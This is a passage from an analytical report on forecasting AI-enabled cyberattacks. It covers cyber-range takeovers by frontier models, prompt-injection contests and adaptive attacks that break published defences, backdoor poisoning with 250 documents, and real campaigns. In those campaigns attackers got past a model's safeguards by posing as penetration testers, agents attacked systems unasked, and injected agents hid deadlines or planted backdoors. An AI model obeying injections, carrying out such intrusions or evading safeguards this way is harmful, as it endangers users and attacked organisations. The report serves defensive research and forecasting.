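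Even a perfectly measured horizon would be hard to turn into a forecast of attacks. If breaking into a typical firm takes an expert six hours, models can't do it reliably until their horizon reaches about six hours, so attacks might hardly get easier for a year and then suddenly become much easier. The 80% standard is also stricter than many criminals need. The attacker in the earlier profit example made money with a 1% success rate, and a model can occasionally complete longer tasks than it can complete reliably. A spy who must not alert the victim with failed attempts needs reliability much more.

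### The 32-step network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but such estimates are rough. Its earlier paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* put the figure at 14 hours.

| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps completed | Runs that reached the end |
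|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not given | 6 of 10 |

With ten runs each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be chance, but the rise from fewer than two steps to a complete takeover is too large to put down to chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out that the progress was not limited to one company, since the second model to finish came from OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

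Counting steps can overstate a model's progress, however, when the slower steps come last. The best run in the earlier paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would have taken an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task, or 43%.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models available in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the model then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This happened within months of the February scores, which were therefore poor evidence that industrial systems would be safe for years.

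The token limit has a large effect on all these results. In the paper, raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. Progress was logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in tokens producing roughly the same improvement. Raising the limit takes no extra skill from the operator and little money. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The time-horizon tests allow only a fortieth as many tokens, so they understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

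### The test behind the NCSC's warning

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest range, "Zero Energy". The NCSC responded the same day with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh.

AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. The testers told the models to obtain the main administrator's credential for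 the research section and gave them no hints.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
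| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would have been less than 5%. But all the runs used the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on a different one. Finding that out would take a dozen networks, and each takes months to build.

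AISI attached many caveats, some serious. It ran the models with their safeguards off. The network had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now that most organisations use cloud services. A router configuration error also let the models reach internal systems directly, although they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in.

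Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as warning against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. One of his reasons was that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

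Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. The people with the best access to the data thus repeatedly underestimated progress. These underestimates are a better reason to expect fast progress than any single doubling time, but a forecaster who assumes the next forecast will also be too low will miss a slowdown.

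### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its models. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same classification.

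Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it finds and develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help. The second is that it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, and AISI said the models' behaviour there supports OpenAI's assessment. The evidence for the first condition is weaker, because Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges on real systems.

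For a forecaster, the designation mainly confirms that a company with full access to the model interprets the tests the same way AISI does. It includes no estimate of how many attacks will follow, and it led to tighter controls that make the publicly available model less useful to criminals than the one AISI tested. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's own set of attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

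### When criminals get the same ability

These controls work only until criminals can get an equally good model without them. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can train the refusals away. Forecasters therefore estimate when criminals will get a given ability by taking the release date of the first closed model that had it and adding the usual lag between closed and open-weight models.

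AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on single tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

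| Closed model | Release | Open equivalent at a lag of 4–7 months | At a lag of 6–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | October 2026–February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | March–July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March–June 2027 | May–September 2027 |

The dates come from simple addition, and they agree with Haigh's forecast that open models with abilities comparable to Astra's will likely appear during 2027. They rest on few observations, because AISI published results for only two open models. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Ranges resemble real intrusions more than puzzles do, so the longer end of the interval deserves more weight for complete attacks, though AISI trusts the puzzles more because it has many more of them.

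AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If the jump came from much larger training runs, open developers may take longer to match it. The first row of the table is an early check. If the shorter lag holds, an open model as good as Mythos Preview should appear by November 2026. If none has appeared by February 2027, the lag has grown again.

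A model's price matters to criminals as well as its ability. A 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy more than 70 runs with DeepSeek. Lower prices help attackers who try many weakly defended targets more than those who want one difficult target, because repeated attempts help little against a step that the model can't do at all.

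The lag also gives defenders time to use the better model first, as the 13 firms in Mosk's study did with Mythos Preview. Four to seven months is long enough for a software company to search its main products for flaws, but probably too short for many of its customers to install the fixes.

O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers in Britain use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI models. Attackers who buy access to closed models don't have to wait for open models to catch up, so the lag for them may be close to zero, although they still face whatever safeguards the developer applies.

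### From a score to a threat

The most common objection to these tests is that nobody defends the simulated networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how much this matters by adding AI agents as defenders. Attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without defenders and in 0–55% with them. In a simulated military network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company network, it only tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

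This large effect means that success rates from undefended ranges greatly overstate how often attacks would succeed against organisations with good defences. It is less reassuring for other organisations, because the researchers found that the outcome depended above all on monitoring, and many small firms have very little. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight while nobody is watching. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time. Simple automatic protection may not be enough either, since *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier models could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines.

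Another objection is that testers give the model a well-defined task, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim, get in, avoid detection and turn the access into money. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes judging models against this whole chain. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, 40 of them inside the victim's network. If a model takes over those 40 hours, 60 remain, so the same gang can carry out at most 1.7 times as many attacks, however well the model scores on a cyber range. A tenfold increase would require AI to take over 90 of the 100 hours.

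The example's weakest point is its assumption that the number of skilled attackers stays the same. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that people without training can now have an agent write and run scripts that once required expertise. If so, the number of attackers grows along with each attacker's output. RAND's researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had left behind in a target system. Real victims who clean up badly after an intrusion may therefore be easier targets than a fresh test range.

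Even an attacker who has the ability may not use it. *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, by Clarke, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying in April 2026 that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". In Zero Energy, the models found routes that nobody had planted, which weakens that argument but doesn't show that criminals want new routes. The NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks used known flaws and ordinary security-testing tools, but attackers could try them more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before.

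Those attacks needed much less ability than Zero Energy did. For organisations that are slow to patch, the falling price of a competent attack is therefore a better warning than the highest score, and a forecast tied to the release of an open equivalent of Astra would come too late. The highest scores are more relevant to well-defended targets such as banks and AI laboratories, which have so far relied on few attackers being skilled enough to break in. AISI has also caught agents attacking systems unasked during its range tests. Hacking scores measure how much damage such an agent could do, but not how likely it is to try.

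## Tests of how easily AI systems can be manipulated

Forecasters who expect attacks on AI to dominate rely on tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. These differ from hacking tests, which measure what a model could do to someone else's system. The forecasters' main candidate for the dominant threat is indirect prompt injection of agents. They argue that developers can't fully remove this weakness and that even a low success rate would produce many successful attacks. The experiments support the first claim better than the second.

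### Why injection is hard to remove

Prompt injection looks like an older problem called SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers by name by pasting whatever the visitor types into a command written in the database language SQL. A visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value to look up and never runs it.

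Language models don't enforce a separation between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C. An application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers put markers between the parts, but Rescorla points out that the markers don't reliably stop the model from confusing the parts. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the system to approve him. Whether the model follows that instruction depends on its training, because no rule in the software forbids it.

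David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that they can't repair a language model in the same way and should instead limit the likelihood and impact of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

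This argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. It is also little help in estimating how much damage to expect. Nobody can fully prevent phishing either, yet the harm it causes varies enormously between organisations. Forecasters need to know how often injection succeeds, what resources it requires, and what the attacker gains.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

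Papers that propose defences often report that almost no attacks get through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the tests behind these results are too easy, because they reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run generic automated ones. A real attacker can study a defence and adjust to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks in this way to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

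| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to filter inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a decoy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

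The first three had let through only about 1% or 2% of the older, fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every one of a selection of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69%. Hundreds of people working on the same problem have an advantage over one program, so this doesn't mean that a typical attacker would do better without automation.

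The results are strong evidence against claims of near-zero risk based on a fixed list of attacks, but weak evidence about how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power, and when they tested filters, their automated attack had access to the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt looked. They deliberately didn't study how hard the attacks were to find. A defence that forces every attacker to spend a week on preparation would count as broken in this test, yet it could still make most attacks unprofitable. The researchers also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

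### Public contests

Contests give a better idea of what many people of varying skill can do to current agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. By the paper's own measure, which gives higher rates, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks, they almost always succeeded against most models within ten tries.

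A later contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with several AI developers and government institutes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it, so a user who saw only that answer would have no reason to undo the damage.

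Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Successes against each model also accumulated at a fairly steady pace. This fits the idea that attackers won't run out of injections the way they might run out of flaws in a finished program. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants who reused one attack with small changes would produce the same pattern.

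Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange with the agent, since participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess both. But the rates are too low in another respect, because they include the failed experiments that led up to each success. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already broken a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. Criminals who can practise in private on a similar agent would send only the version that worked. Their success rate could then be much closer to 50% than to 0.5%, provided that the victim's agent resembled the one they practised on.

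Successful attacks also carried over from one company's models to another's. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These results seem to weaken IBM's forecast that criminals would wait for the AI market to consolidate.

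### Whether newer models are harder to manipulate

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the testing reports released with new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's results on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection.

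| Model | Attacker succeeds at the first attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

The injection rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, in about two months. It hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust" than Sol, but even if Astra's rate were half of Sol's, it would be five times that of Opus 5. Differences between developers are thus larger than differences between one model and its successor. Attackers can choose which agent to attack, so the injection rate of the weakest widely used agent may matter more than that of the most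 robust one.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to manipulate. In the 2026 contest, models with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly less vulnerable, but with only 13 models, the relationship could easily be due to chance. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview at withstanding attacks on agents. Google's models did improve. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favors the newer model, though, because participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro.

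The same problem could affect the benchmark results. The contest's organisers shared attacks with the developers of the tested models to help them improve those models. A model may learn to resist known attacks much better than it resists new ones, as happened with the defences that let through 1% of old attacks and 95% of adaptive ones. Gray Swan plans to run new contests every quarter, and a model's first contest after release should be the more reliable test.

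The rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

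Five months later, The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The scenarios weren't a random sample of what such agents encounter, and an attacker would look for one that nobody tested. Even with a random sample, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. It is still good evidence that a developer can make injection much harder in a particular setting. Forecasters who extrapolate from the 2025 contests tend to miss this.

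### Many attempts and many targets

A low attack success rate may still be dangerous because attackers can try again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate to 1%, and describes this as a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

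| Success rate per independent attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If the attack success rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, an attacker needs only about five times as many attempts to succeed. An automated attacker could make the extra attempts in minutes if nobody stopped it.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an especially strong set of attacks on that model had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one.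 Repeated failures can also reveal an attacker. David C recommends that companies log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need to refine an attack before it works.

The simple calculation thus exaggerates the danger to a single well-monitored target, but it is a better guide to an attack on many targets at once. If a criminal sends a malicious email to 100,000 AI assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, he gets 200 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model with similar instructions, the email may work on nearly all of them or on hardly any. Most such campaigns would then achieve little and a few would succeed on a very large scale, so several quiet years would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

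### Data poisoning

Attackers can also manipulate a model before anyone uses it by poisoning its training data. Researchers used to measure the difficulty by the share of the data an attacker would need to control. One earlier experiment assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. If the required share is fixed, poisoning should get harder as models grow and train on more data.

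*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents weren't enough to plant it. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

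Almost anyone could publish 250 documents on the internet, so the finding suggests that some kinds of poisoning are easy. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the target behaviour because they could measure it during training. They leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent performing a malicious action only in certain contexts, would take more documents. Their largest model was also almost certainly much smaller than today's frontier models, so assuming that the same number of documents would work on those is an extrapolation.

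After this first stage, developers continue to train a model to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive this training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

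Another of their experiments is more concerning because it tested behaviour closer to what an attacker would want. They poisoned the later training of two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that the models would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data for the Llama model grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But data for later training doesn't come straight from the open web, so an attacker would need something like an accomplice at a contractor that supplies it. Researchers know much less about how feasible that is.

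Defenders have a better chance against data poisoning than against prompt injection because the poisoner has to act first, and the developer can then search the data and test the finished model. Detection is still difficult because a backdoor stays hidden in any test that lacks the trigger, and Rescorla doubts that developers can eliminate poisoning completely. The poisoner must also wait until someone trains a model on the poisoned documents, and then get the trigger into the model's input. Anyone who can put a trigger on a web page that an agent will read could put an injection there instead and see results the same day, so criminals will probably prefer injection for as long as it works. Poisoning is better suited to a state that can wait and wants access to systems it can't reach in other ways.

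### Limiting what an agent can do

The main reply to these results is that a company can accept a manipulable model if the model can't do much harm. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works by limiting the harm a model can do, so their results aren't evidence against this approach. David C relays a simple version of it, in which a model that reads material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't forward messages from a company's mailbox, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

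The Frontier Model Forum describes another version, based on what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially dangerous if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents an attacker from using an injection to steal the data. For example, an assistant that can send messages only to approved addresses can't send the data to an attacker.

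More elaborate designs try to keep all three under control. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. It can then prevent a confidential file from going to an address that came from an outside web page. Ordinary software makes this decision, so persuading the model doesn't help an attacker. PYMNTS describes a similar Microsoft system called FIDES.

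A hard limit on an agent's access is worth more than a lower injection rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hijacked agent can cause $10,000 of damage with full access and $100 with restricted access. At an injection rate of 0.2%, the expected loss per attack is $20 with full access and $0.20 with restricted access. If someone then finds an attack that works half the time, the expected loss rises to $5,000 with full access but only $50 with restricted access. Companies can't rule out such a discovery, because the low rates measured so far cover only the attacks that testers tried.

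Rescorla, however, calls such restrictions "at best a partial solution", because they can block a dangerous action but can't stop a model from giving a false answer. For instance, a researcher found 18 scientific papers with hidden requests for praise, and an AI reviewer needs no special permission to respond with a favourable review.

The 2026 contest included harmful actions close to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marked a message about an important contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In another, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserted a backdoor. Restrictions on tools would not prevent either attack, because an email agent must be able to mark messages and a coding agent must be able to write code. Such restrictions would be more effective against theft, since a thief usually has to get data or money out. If companies adopted them widely,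 the remaining attacks would probably shift towards sabotage and deception, which are harder for criminals to profit from.

The larger difficulty is that restrictions make agents less useful. People want an email assistant because it can read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies, which are the three parts of the trifecta. A company can instead ask a person to approve risky actions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through these requests without reading them. Competition between vendors also favours assistants that ask for approval less often.

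SQL injection had a complete technical fix, but it is still a discouraging precedent. David C writes that the attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL had become central to many websites but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches for safe settings to become the default, and he fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks. Permissions could therefore contain most of the damage in principle but still fail to do so in the next few years. For a forecast over that period, the number of agents with all three parts of the trifecta is a more useful warning sign than the injection rate in the latest system card.

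## Records of attacks by criminals and states

Records of real attacks show how some attackers have used AI, which tests of its capabilities cannot show. In the records for 2025 and 2026, criminals and spies mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. People who attacked AI systems mostly targeted keys and passwords. Prompt injections, which researchers study closely, are hard to find in these records.

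### How much of the work AI does

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later, it reported an attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group called GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company that was testing defences. Anthropic reported that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

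If that percentage measured hours of skilled work, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. But it may measure steps instead, and the steps left to people may be the slowest. Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. They stood out because they used an agent to chain the techniques together.

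AI can also do most of its work before an attack begins. In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker developing malware inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes the case under the name STAC6994. About a dozen AI agents read published research on attack techniques, wrote code to reproduce them and tested it against security products from Sophos and CrowdStrike, with an unprotected machine for comparison. The agents cut weeks of work to days, producing nearly 80 modules and trying more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. A person reviewed the results. The agents reported almost universal success in their notes, but Sophos found the evidence didn't fully support this.

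The operator went on to steal data and deploy ransomware. Sophos found no AI in the finished malware, so a victim would have seen an ordinary ransomware attack. By contrast, LameHug, which Ukrainian authorities link to the Russian group APT28, queries an open-weight model while it runs to get commands suited to the infected machine. These queries leave a trace in the victim's network traffic.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a case in which an attacker gave orders over Telegram to an AI agent running on DeepSeek. The agent listed targets, found exploit tools and started attacks without further help. But the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. Labeling the case simply "AI-driven" in an incident database would overstate what the agent achieved.

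### The ARTEX campaigns

Attackers in several campaigns in late 2026 used ARTEX, an AI program for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. Its agents run entirely on other companies' models. On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and showed no visible safeguards when users described their requests as penetration testing. Attackers evidently didn't need an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the developer withdrew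 ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate.

In the best-known case, attackers targeted customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. In Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the FBI refers to "attempted authentication" at more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate Microsoft 365 environments. Some news reports described these attempts as successful. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, Huntress found sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants, with more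 than 300 successes.

| ARTEX campaign | Targeted or attempted | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise customers | more than 2,250 tenants | at least 162 tenants |
| Password guessing by Storm-0940 | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | none |
| The Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda | more than 200 organisations | "at least nine" or "about 140" |
| South Korean banks | 3 named banks | data on about 67,000 people |
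| South Korean gang, seven arrests | more than 90 organisations | about 8.2 million records |

Two reports on the security company CrowdStrike's findings give different figures for Vapor Panda. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives at least nine compromised organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives about 140 breached targets. These figures imply success rates of about 5% and about 70%. The reports may define success differently, but a forecaster who used either figure without checking could be wrong by a factor of 15.

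AI explains the speed of the ConnectWise attack better than its success. The attackers got in with stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications, and it is unclear how they obtained them. All of their more than 151,000 automated password guesses failed, largely because the accounts locked. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a script working from a list, something that doesn't require AI.

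The FBI's most quoted figure is that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this describes the fastest cases, not the average. The same article reports that the South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. These campaigns fit the economic theory well, because AI let attackers try many poorly defended targets with little effort.

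### The base rate

The NCSC's figures indicate how common serious attacks are, whether or not they use AI. The 2026 figures come from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
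| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, even as AI models became much better at hacking. There may have been fewer serious attacks, defenders may have stopped more of them early, or the NCSC may have applied its categories differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, counted 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. That is two and a half times the number of nationally significant incidents in a largely overlapping year, so a trend in one category is weak evidence of a trend in the other.

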